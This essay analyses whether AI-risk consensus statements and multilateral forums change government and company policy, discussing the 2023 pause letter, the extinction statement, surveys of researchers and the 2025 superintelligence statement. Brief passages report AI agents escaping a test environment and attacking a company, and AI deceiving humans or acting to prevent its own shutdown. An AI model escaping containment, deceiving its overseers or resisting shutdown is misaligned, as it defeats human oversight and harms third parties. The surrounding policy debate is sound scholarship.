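# Do consensus statements and UN forums influence AI policy? The criticisms and the replies

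## The strategy, the objections to it and the defence

Since 2023, people who fear catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence have put much of their effort into consensus statements and multilateral forums. Consensus statements are short texts or expert reports whose authority comes from who has agreed to them. They include an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and a one-sentence warning about extinction. Multilateral forums are the standing bodies and meetings in which many governments negotiate. They include several United Nations processes and a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Most of the resulting texts are non-binding, meaning they create no legal duty and carry no penalty for breach. People who share the same fears disagree about whether this work has changed what governments and AI companies do. The disagreement matters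 more now that the United States, home to most of the leading companies, has turned against international rules for AI.

### How the strategy arose, and what changed in 2025

The strategy took shape while governments were receptive. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) recounts that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and OpenAI head Sam Altman had all called for a new international AI body. Their models for it were the UN's climate panel, which assesses science, and its nuclear agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

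Advocates had reasons besides the favourable mood for working through consensus statements and UN forums. Ministers cannot check whether a future AI system might escape human control, so they have to rely on agreement among many experts instead of a demonstration. A government may also fear that regulating alone would drive its AI industry abroad, so it can act more easily if others do too.

The US government, the most important one for AI policy, then reversed its position. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order, one of 78 orders and memoranda cancelled in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Three days later, in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he made "global AI dominance" the aim of US policy and told officials to review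 everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. In February Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The organisers had already changed the event's name from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit". Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* presents this change as perhaps the best illustration of how political interest comes and goes.

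In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a UN debate that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to govern AI. Axios (2025) inferred that the US might stay out of any global agreement made after an AI disaster. Kratsios repeated the position in New Delhi the following February, saying "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

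The US is rejecting the venue more than it is denying every risk. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that a State Department official saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms". Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the technology had "some bad elements" which needed careful management. In the same speech, covered in Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". So convincing US officials that the danger is real would not by itself persuade them to accept a treaty.

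Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar, had described the underlying difficulty while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft. *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, published in Just Security, argued that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and vice versa. Companies hold most of the leverage. They produced all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models released in 2022, and they have strong incentives to keep releasing more powerful ones. Large states have the legal tools to regulate AI but hesitate to use them for fear of losing innovation to rivals. Smaller states mostly adopt rules that others make. If Chesterman is right, advocates will find the most support among those who can do the least to help them, so high attendance at a UN forum is weak evidence of progress.

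### What would count as influence

Much of the argument is confused because one side uses "influence" to mean press coverage and the other uses it to mean law. Policy researchers divide policymaking into stages. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) distinguishes between getting an issue onto a government's agenda, getting a measure adopted and carrying it out, with many proposals failing between these stages. Five steps are useful for assessing AI statements and forums.

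| Step | Reached when | Not enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Officials or the press discuss the warning | A long list of signatories |
| Agenda | A government or forum sets out to decide on a measure, for example through a bill or a negotiating mandate | A speech that mentions the risk |
| Adopted text | A body that can speak for governments agrees on wording | A draft, or a chair's summary |
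| Binding duty | Someone must comply and faces a penalty for refusing | A pledge or a recommendation |
| Changed conduct | A company or government does something it would not otherwise have done | An act that was coming anyway |

Progress on one step does not guarantee the next. Signé cites research on the US Congress in which public attention to AI on social media shifted legislators' attention when the subject was economics but not when it was ethics. The steps can also happen out of order, since a company can change its conduct without a law or the prospect of one. And a government can reverse a step, as the US did when Trump revoked Biden's order.

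The last step is the hardest to establish. The fact that a law came after a statement is weak evidence that the statement influenced it. Better evidence would be officials citing the statement when they explain a decision, the statement's wording reappearing in the law, or the same people drafting the statement and the law.

### No power

The simplest objection is that statements and forums confer legitimacy but no power. In terms of the table, the work stops at adopted text. For example, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021. Roberts and colleagues report that, when they wrote, fewer than a quarter had worked with the agency on the tools for implementing it, and that the others had faced no repercussions.

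A government can also sign a consensus statement without having changed its position. The US declined to join the Paris summit's statement in 2025 and then signed the New Delhi declaration in 2026, along with all the other G7 countries and China, as Brookings reported. But its delegation rejected global governance at the New Delhi summit.

The objection would gain support if forums kept adopting texts and signatories kept behaving as before. It would lose support if an investigator could trace even one burdensome change in a signatory's conduct to a text, or if a forum produced binding law. Binding law is a real possibility. Roberts and colleagues saw more promise in the Council of Europe's AI convention, then in draft, because states that ratify it must write it into domestic law, but they warned that states had been slow to ratify the Council's earlier conventions.

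### Diluted language

Critics also say that the need for agreement weakens grave warnings until everyone can accept the wording. Roberts and colleagues point to "fairness", a principle that every G20 government supports. In their account, the EU applies it to facial recognition by banning the technology, while China, citing social stability, permits systems that recognise ethnicity. The principle is too broad to rule out either policy.

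The political scientist Arild Underdal gave the general version in a 1980 study of fisheries. In *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, Hovi and Sprinz restate his proposition that governments will get no further than the "least enthusiastic party" is willing to go if they can act only when every significant party agrees and they weigh each measure separately from any wider bargain. The law need not hold if some parties can go ahead without the others, or can win a reluctant party's consent with a concession elsewhere.

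Suppose, for example, that five states are negotiating an AI safety rule where none exists, and can set its strictness anywhere from 0 to 10. They prefer 1, 4, 7, 8 and 9, and each will accept a rule up to its preferred level but vote against anything stricter. If the decision must be unanimous, the result is 1, because the first state blocks anything stricter. If a majority is enough, the states that prefer 7, 8 and 9 can adopt a rule of 7. Suppose they do, and the second state complies despite being outvoted, but the first stays out.

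Now suppose the first state holds three quarters of the world's computing power. The strict majority rule then covers only the remaining quarter, while the weak unanimous rule covers everything. One could score each rule by multiplying its strictness by its coverage, which gives 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 for the majority rule and 1 × 1 = 1 for the unanimous one. The majority rule scores higher until the first state's share reaches six sevenths. But the score is misleading if a single uncontrolled system could cause the catastrophe, because the danger then lies in the computing power that the rule does not cover.

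Critics take the example to show that the forum fails either way. It can adopt a rule that requires almost nothing of anyone, or a serious rule that applies only to the states that matter least. In their view, the only number worth changing is the first state's 1, and the people who can change it work in that state's own legislature and companies.

Defenders answer that the numbers can change. Four governments that apply a rule of 7 learn how to run it, and they have a text ready if the first state's government changes. Hovi and Sprinz describe how other EU members got Britain to concede in the 1980s over pollution from large power plants, despite its veto, by isolating it and compensating its former allies. They also point out that unanimity protects a rule once it exists, since a single supporter can block its repeal. Both points apply less to AI at the UN, because Britain had reasons to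 stay on good terms with the union it was bargaining in, and a state that never joined a rule doesn't need to repeal it.

Underdal later added that only "pivotal" parties, those whose participation an agreement needs, hold a veto in practice. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, came into force even though the US rejected it. But the US looks pivotal for AI. In autumn 2026 France tried to form a G7 group to test advanced models and share incident reports. The US would not join a statement with the other six, according to UA.News' *USA odrzuciły francuską inicjatywę G7 ws. bezpieczeństwa AI* (2026), and France published only a summary in its own name.

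Under majority voting, a majority that can outvote reluctant states can also choose a subject other than safety. The example leaves out this risk because it puts every state on one scale. In November 2026 a UN General Assembly committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, over Western opposition. Its sponsors wanted wider access to the technology for developing countries and no monopoly by a few states and companies, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

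The charge of dilution is the easiest of the four to check, because one can compare the experts' warning, or an early draft, with the wording that governments adopted. It counts in favour of the charge if governments dropped specific prohibitions, and against it if they kept a strict clause. The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which work by consensus, provide the longest record.

### Manufactured consensus

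Sceptics also say that organisers make experts appear to agree by choosing the signatories, the panel members or the wording. There is some support for this charge, as Roberts and colleagues found little consensus about which AI problems deserve priority and noted a split between scholars who focus on existential threats and those who do not. Even hundreds of eminent signatures do not show what share of the field agrees with a statement.

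To judge whether the panel behind a consensus statement was stacked, one would want to know who chose its members, whether dissenters could record their dissent, and whether researchers whom the organisers did not select give similar answers when surveyed. An independent survey that matched the statement would largely answer the charge.

A longer list of signatories may not matter politically, because an official who regards concern about existential risk as ideology will see the list as a sign of how far the ideology has spread. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation" in 2025, although other governments had repeatedly voiced concern about it.

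### Displacement

Some critics call statements and forums a substitute for influence, implying that they displace work that would achieve more. This is a stronger criticism than calling them useless, because a futile letter that takes an afternoon does no harm, but one that absorbs a small movement's staff, money and political contacts might.

There are other ways to influence AI policy. Jess Whittlestone, who advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggests policies that reduce AI risk and also serve goals governments already have, such as preparing for AI-enabled cyberattacks or improving officials' ability to monitor what new systems can do. Others lobby legislators directly.

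To support the displacement claim, a critic would have to show that the same people or funds faced a choice, and that the alternative got further up the steps with similar resources. It would count against the claim if the groups behind the statements also did the lobbying, or if legislators had listened because of the statements. Budgets and calendars would be better evidence than arguments. Without them, a comparison of results can show that lobbying works, but not whether statements took people or money away from it.

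### The groundwork argument

Defenders make one claim about the present and another about the future. The first is that statements create common knowledge, meaning that people hold a view, know that others hold it, and know that the others know this. A researcher or official who worries privately may keep quiet for fear of being alone, and a public statement with many names removes that fear. This would count as influence on attention, and perhaps on the agenda. Evidence for it would be people who began to speak after a statement appeared and gave the statement as their reason.

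The claim about the future is the groundwork argument, that statements and forums prepare texts, people and institutions that governments will use later. Its theory comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who in 1984 described policymaking as three separate streams. In one, people come to see something as a problem; in another, specialists work out solutions; the third is politics, including elections, interest groups and public moods. A policy window is the short period when the three meet and a proposal that could not pass before can pass. A crisis or a change of administration may open it. It may close because the crisis passes or because, as the Commons Library puts it in a summary of Kingdon, no single alternative emerges. Attention often moves on before anyone can draft a solution from scratch, so a solution has to be ready beforehand.

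Whittlestone applies the idea to AI. She argues that political interest will rise and fall, and that advocates should write blueprints for regulation that no government would pass today, so that the blueprints are ready after an incident or a change of government. Chesterman is less comfortable with this dependence on crisis. States negotiated the nuclear agency while the world still felt the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and AI had produced nothing comparable when he wrote.

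This defence is in tension with Underdal's law. Whittlestone's blueprints are valuable because nobody has had to agree to them yet, whereas every signatory to a summit declaration has already accepted it. A government that turns to the declaration in a crisis may therefore find a rule only as strict as the least ambitious signatory would accept. This makes the groundwork argument stronger for expert reports, draft treaties and trained staff than for negotiated communiqués, unless governments will need the forum itself, with its contacts and its habit of meeting.

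Signé reports the political scientist Thomas Birkland's finding that dramatic events do not always open a window for policy change. Much depends on whether the causes of the harm are clear and whether organised groups are ready to use the moment. That supports preparation in general, but the companies also have lobbyists, and the finding does not settle who will be best prepared.

The argument's weak point is that its supporters can explain away any failure by saying that the window has not opened yet. Testing it requires an event that clearly drew governments' attention, and a reasonable time afterwards. The defence is supported if officials then adopt measures whose wording, staff or institutions come from the earlier work, and do so faster than they could have without it. It is not supported if they improvise, take their text from industry, or fail to act and leave the prepared texts unused.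 The AI incidents of 2026 are the first serious opportunity for such a test.

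## The pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023

The pause letter and the extinction statement, both from the spring of 2023, set the pattern for later consensus statements on AI. The letter contained a demand that companies could plainly meet or refuse, and they did not meet it. The heads of the leading companies did sign the extinction statement, which contained no specific demand.

### A demand and a sentence

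The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute is an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to one quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols. The letter also proposed measures that would take longer, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm that AI causes.

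Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, and the total reached 27,565 by 5 May. They included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A few DeepMind researchers signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. Signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* put their number at over 350. This time Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Bengio and Hinton share a Turing Award, the highest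 prize in computing, with Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist and did not sign.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told The New York Times why the statement was so short. The people he wanted to sign it disagreed about which risks were worst and what to do about them, and he thought a long list of interventions would dilute the message. He also made the common-knowledge argument, saying he wanted to correct the belief, common even among AI researchers, that only a handful of people held such fears. Many held them privately, he said, and he called the statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders.

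The extinction statement left out any remedy but kept its warning about as grave as a warning can be, whereas critics of consensus statements usually complain that the need for agreement weakens the warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, told Fast Company that the sentence sounds true whether one thinks the problem is "sorta under control" or expects AI to kill everyone by default, and called it "a tent large enough to include me". So a signature showed that someone took the risk seriously, but not how likely they thought it was or what they would accept to reduce it.

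### What companies and governments did in the following year

The letter's one request to companies was a six-month pause. No pause took place, and it is hard to find any related change in their conduct. Musk announced his AI company, xAI, in July 2023 and released its first model in November. Google and Anthropic had both released rivals to GPT-4 by March 2024.

Governments did more. In July, leading companies gave the White House voluntary safety commitments. In October, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to report safety-test results for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This requirement resembles the letter's request that governments track highly capable systems. At the Bletchley summit in November, governments commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety. Bengio, who had signed both texts, went on to lead the report,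 so he links it to them.

Biden's order is still not strong evidence that the two texts influenced policy. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) noted in their reply to the extinction statement that the British prime minister's office had already invoked extinction risk and that a White House strategy document had mentioned it. Attention was therefore rising before the statement appeared. The idea of monitoring computing power was not new either, since the pause letter quotes an OpenAI statement about limiting the growth of computing power used for new models. The two texts probably added to the attention and may have helped put AI safety on the agenda. Crediting them with the order would require explaining why officials who had just seen ChatGPT and GPT-4 arrive would otherwise have done nothing.

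### Signatories who could have acted themselves

Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google researcher, objected to the extinction statement because AI executives had signed it. "We’ll know it isn’t just theater when they quit their jobs" and unplug the data centres, she said in Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?* She compared them to a US president who publishes a plea for someone to issue an executive order.

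Whittaker's objection applies to the heads of laboratories but not to the academics on the same list, who had no AI development to stop. Defenders of the executives usually argue that a company that stops alone loses its lead to a less careful rival, so only a shared rule would help. That defence would be more convincing if the executives had welcomed shared rules when legislators offered them. Altman proposed to the US Senate that the government license AI developers, but he also threatened to withdraw OpenAI's services from the European Union if it "overregulated" AI. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters in 2026 that companies overstate how far this is purely a coordination problem and that they could stop unilaterally. Whittaker's objection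 fits Musk even better than the people she was talking about, because he signed a letter against racing when he had already incorporated another competitor.

### Whether extinction deserved to be a priority

Lazar and colleagues accepted that progress in AI might have raised the chance of extinction, but they refused to call it a global priority because, they argued, such a priority must be urgent as well as important. If the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the executives among them should shut their data centres at once. If they instead believed that the danger depended on a scientific advance nobody could foresee, harms already under way should come first. The three also expected people to misuse AI disastrously well before an AI went wrong by itself, and they feared that rules against rogue AI would entrench the companies whose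 leaders were asking for them.

This overlooks that a danger some years away can still be urgent, because safety research and international agreements also take years. Lazar and colleagues thought that most signatories expected a long wait, but that was a guess, and the one-sentence statement was too short to check it against. They recommended building institutions that reduce present risks and can take on new ones, which is close to what defenders of the groundwork argument want.

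Narayanan had earlier criticized the pause letter on AI Snake Oil, the blog he ran with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* pairs each danger in the letter with a harm that was already occurring. It pairs a flood of machine-made propaganda with the mistakes people make when they trust chatbots too much, and the end of all work with companies' use of artists' pictures without payment. Its more practical criticism is that a pause treats AI like nuclear weapons, although language models are far cheaper to build and many people already know how to build them.

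Parts of this argument have held up. The blog warned in 2023 that hackers could make AI assistants connected to other software take harmful actions. But it treated loss of control as science fiction, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. The attack was far from an extinction event, but it was not a case of careless or malicious use either.

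Both essays rest on the displacement charge, that attention to extinction comes at the expense of present harms. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which promotes ethical AI development, called the extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Hendrycks answered that attending only to present harms would be as reckless as ignoring them. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it but no less concerned about immediate harms, and people remained more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Legislatures have limited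 days in session, however, and the experiments cannot show whether time spent on extinction leaves them less time for other subjects.

### The letter as a club

Some of the people who most regret the pause letter share the fears behind it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, declined to sign it in 2023 but was glad that it existed. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he calls that reaction a mistake. He writes that opponents have for years used the letter as "a club" against anyone who raises the dangers of advanced AI, as if every such person had wanted to halt development in 2023 or wants to halt it now. He also thinks the letter weakened the extinction statement, which he signed and thought far better.

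He gives his impression of the debate and does not count cases, but his post includes an example. When the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called it a "Stop AI" letter, although the prohibition would not have covered ordinary AI development.

If Mowshowitz is right, the letter did its damage partly because it was specific. A demand with a threshold and a duration can fail publicly, and opponents can then attribute it to people who never made it. The extinction statement set no test, so nobody can say it failed or hold a signatory to it. Mowshowitz suggests asking the signatories to reaffirm it, because he thinks many of them have since become worse on AI risk.

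### Signatures without a denominator

We know how many people signed the pause letter by early May 2023, but not how many read it and declined, so we can't calculate what share of its readers signed. The count also needed correcting. The Future of Life Institute (2023) admitted that someone had maliciously added names before publication, though it vouched for the signatories at the top of the list. It also conceded that not all the signatories fully agreed with the letter.

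In 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of the largest laboratories. Irving put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade says that its sample is unrepresentative, because it approached people through its own contacts and those who agreed mainly had something to say. The interviews show that such views exist inside the companies, but not how common they are.

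Surveys sent to a defined group do better. AI Impacts, a research organisation, contacts people who have published at leading AI venues and asks them, among other things, for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) presents the 2023 edition, in which 2,778 researchers took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that about 20,000 received the invitation and that half of those who answered put the probability at 5% or more. AI Impacts ran the next edition in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Among the 1,489 people who answered the question, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18%. About a tenth of those invited responded to the survey.

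Such a low response rate leaves much uncertain. Suppose that half of all 2,778 participants in 2023 would have said 5% or more. The true share among the 20,000 invited would then be about 7% if everyone who ignored the invitation would have given a lower figure, and about 93% if they would all have said 5% or more. Neither extreme is plausible, but a survey, unlike a petition, lets a sceptic calculate these limits and argue about where between them the answer lies.

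Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined the invitation after reading the questions because he thought many of them assumed the existential-risk point of view. If people who found the premise silly also tended to decline, the survey overstates how common the worry is. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the organisers randomly assigned respondents different wordings of the question, and that all three produced a median of 5% or 10% in 2023. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on one wording, but it does not show how the people who declined would have answered.

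### What the middle answer hides

The mean in the 2024 survey is nearly twice the median because a minority gave very high figures. The 2023 answers varied just as widely. According to VentureBeat, 68% of participants thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, while close to 58% called extremely bad outcomes a "nontrivial possibility", so at least a quarter held both views. One in ten put the probability of outcomes comparable to human extinction at 25% or more.

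Given these numbers, the charge of manufactured consensus looks half right. Hendrycks was correct that concern went well beyond a handful of people, and the organisers of the extinction statement did not invent it. But readers who took the signatures to mean that AI experts expect a catastrophe were mistaken, and the one-sentence statement contained nothing to correct that impression.

People with similar training disagree so much partly because they expect AI to improve at different speeds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts to suppose that capabilities advance rapidly by 2030. On that assumption, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI. Someone who expects slow progress can accept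 those figures and still worry much less.

Severin Field found a different divide in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts. The experts fell into two clusters: one saw AI as a controllable tool, the other as an agent that people might fail to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and their own survival. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Their unfamiliarity may explain their lack of concern, or they may have ignored the literature because they already thought it implausible, and a single survey cannot show which.

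Survey results also depend on how terms are defined. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in a Delphi study, a method in which participants see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. The study counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, so this result is less alarming than it sounds beside the AI Impacts results. The organisers of a Delphi study still choose whom to ask, but every participant rates every risk, so the result includes the views of any sceptics on the panel.

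Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models gave a figure of 10%, whereas the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Kauk cautions that the models probably echo their training data, which includes published polls of experts. Human experts read those polls too, so their agreement may also be weaker evidence than if they had formed their views separately.

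### From knowing that experts agree to supporting a policy

Even an undisputed consensus would affect politics only if people changed their minds when they heard about it. The best evidence on whether they do comes from research on climate change. For *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Većkalov and colleagues recruited 10,527 people online and told some of them that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. They measured the effect as *d*, the difference between the average answers of two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary.

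The message did a lot to correct people's estimates of how far scientists agree (*d* = 0.47), so the average person who saw it gave a higher estimate than about 68% of those who did not. It barely changed people's own beliefs about climate change (*d* between 0.06 and 0.10), where the equivalent figure is 52% to 54%, and it did not directly increase support for public action. A second version, which added that scientists regard climate change as a crisis, worked no better.

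People can learn that experts agree without wanting the government to do anything new. Advocates of AI consensus statements should expect no more than this from a single message to the public, and perhaps less. Climate scientists can report near-unanimity about something already happening, whereas the median AI researcher sees a 10% chance of disaster, with a wide spread on either side. Some people would find that figure reassuring. Ministers and their advisers might react differently, because they have to justify their decisions and can cite an expert statement when they do, but an experiment on the public cannot show whether they would.

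It therefore helps to ask researchers directly what action they favour instead of inferring it from their probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Unlike the extinction statement or a median probability, this result indicates whether researchers want development slowed or stopped, though not how much slowing they want or who should enforce it.

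### Bommasani's alternative

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) proposes replacing signature collection with a consensus procedure led by NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. He argues that AI policy has plenty of research and some good summaries of it, above all the report led by Bengio, but no established way for scientists to work out what they agree on. He thinks AI summits cannot provide one because they are too tied to politics and their discussions lack the necessary technical depth.

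His model is the UN's climate panel. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects from them for expertise and for balance between regions and disciplines. These experts debate until they reach a reasoned agreement, without voting. Where they cannot agree, they express their uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical ranges of likelihood and record any dissent. Governments then edit the summary line by line, but scientists can veto changes that misstate the science. Anyone who suspects that the organisers stacked such a panel can look up who chose its members and what the dissenters wrote, but the organisers of the 2023 texts offered no comparable process or record.

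Bommasani suggests trials that NeurIPS could run easily: a standing working group, a track for papers that try to settle disputes, and debates with a survey of participants before and after. The surveys would show what share of participants agree, which a list of signatures does not, although conference attendees are not a random sample of the field and many work for companies with a stake in the outcome. Bommasani acknowledges this conflict of interest and thinks the conference could manage it as it does in peer review.

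He also expects colleagues to object that AI researchers disagree too deeply for this to work. He replies that climate scientists disagreed vehemently too, and that people who differ about the future can still agree on how to measure things. He therefore proposes topics such as which tests of AI models are reliable enough for a law to require, and how a law should identify the most dangerous models, for example by the computing power used to train them, as Biden's order did.

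Agreement on those questions would give officials something to put into a regulation, which the extinction statement never did. But Bommasani reports a criticism of the climate panel, that authors who need consensus tend to focus on expected outcomes, where they can agree on numbers, and play down extreme ones. This criticism matters more for AI, where he says experts disagree most about extreme risks. A procedure that met all his requirements could produce a sound consensus on how to test models but very little on extinction.

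## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It makes a demand, as the letter did, but like the extinction statement it sets no date or technical threshold that anyone could fail to meet. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the project. A note above the text defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute said it aimed to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

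### A coalition with different reasons

The statement had 32,214 signatures when Mowshowitz wrote about it that month. The total later passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* noted that people who rarely appear on the same list also signed. They included former Trump aide Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

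Max Tegmark, the institute's president, has said they signed for different reasons. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw loss of control as a threat to national security. Bannon didn't want workers living on handouts once machines could do every job. Religious leaders thought superintelligence would harm human dignity.

Signatories also disagreed about what they had signed. In the launch release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Russell said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He took it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Tegmark said in the same release that experts "want to ban it".

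The list is good evidence that worry about superintelligence extends beyond one political faction. But Bannon and Prince Harry are no better placed than other laypeople to judge whether engineers can control such a system, so the list is weak evidence about the danger.

### What the poll asked

The institute released a poll with the statement and highlighted two figures: 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, and only 5% supported the status quo. The polling firm, Bryson Gillette, had surveyed 2,000 US adults by text message and online panel. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm's report on the poll, shows that both figures need qualifying.

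The 64% combines two answers. Thirty per cent of respondents said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34% would allow it once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Both groups oppose building it now, so both support a prohibition today. But nearly half of them chose a permanent prohibition, so the figure overstates support for the statement's own terms. Fortune (2025) reported that all 64% wanted to wait for proof of safety.

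The 5% chose to develop the technology "as quickly as possible". The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) calls this support for the status quo. But about 11% more chose development through normal business processes, which describes the status quo at least as well. Tegmark's claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" counts this 11% as not wanting a race, along with everyone whose answer was ambiguous or missing.

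Respondents also read a description of superhuman AI before they answered questions about its benefits and risks. It covered enormous benefits, extreme risks, and the view of many researchers that the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or weeks. Many probably had no settled view beforehand, so their answers may be reactions to the description more than opinions they would vote on.

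Respondents to the poll could support several competing policies. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support, and an immediate pause on advanced AI had 64%, a separate result that happens to match the headline figure. Regulating AI like ordinary software was also more popular than the pause. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular option, so some of them must have supported both. The poll therefore doesn't show legislators which policy voters would choose if they could have only one.

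Bryson Gillette also found that 72% of people who scored high on a test of AI knowledge opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those who scored low. This gap is partly due to the scoring. The test counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, so people who accepted evidence of danger scored higher. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more favourable to development.

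### Ball's objection

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the statement counterproductive and silly. He had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser. The following month he explained his reasons at length in a debate with Tegmark, which Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

Ball thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast. His first objection to a ban is that it needs a legal definition of superintelligence, and he thinks any definition would cover systems that most people would want. He imagines a system that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, writes code and reasons about law better than anyone, and speeds up scientific research, including AI research. He expects such a system by about 2030 and doesn't think it would necessarily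 be dangerous.

Ball argues that scientists cannot agree superintelligence is safe, as the statement requires, by speculation alone, because someone has to build at least large parts of the system and study them in a constrained setting. The ban forbids this, so the law would have to exempt an approved group, which would then have a monopoly. That group would perhaps be a global cartel run by governments, because a ban in one country would leave others free to go ahead. Ball doubts that governments would cooperate so closely, and he thinks the result would be dangerous if they did. He therefore says that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign".

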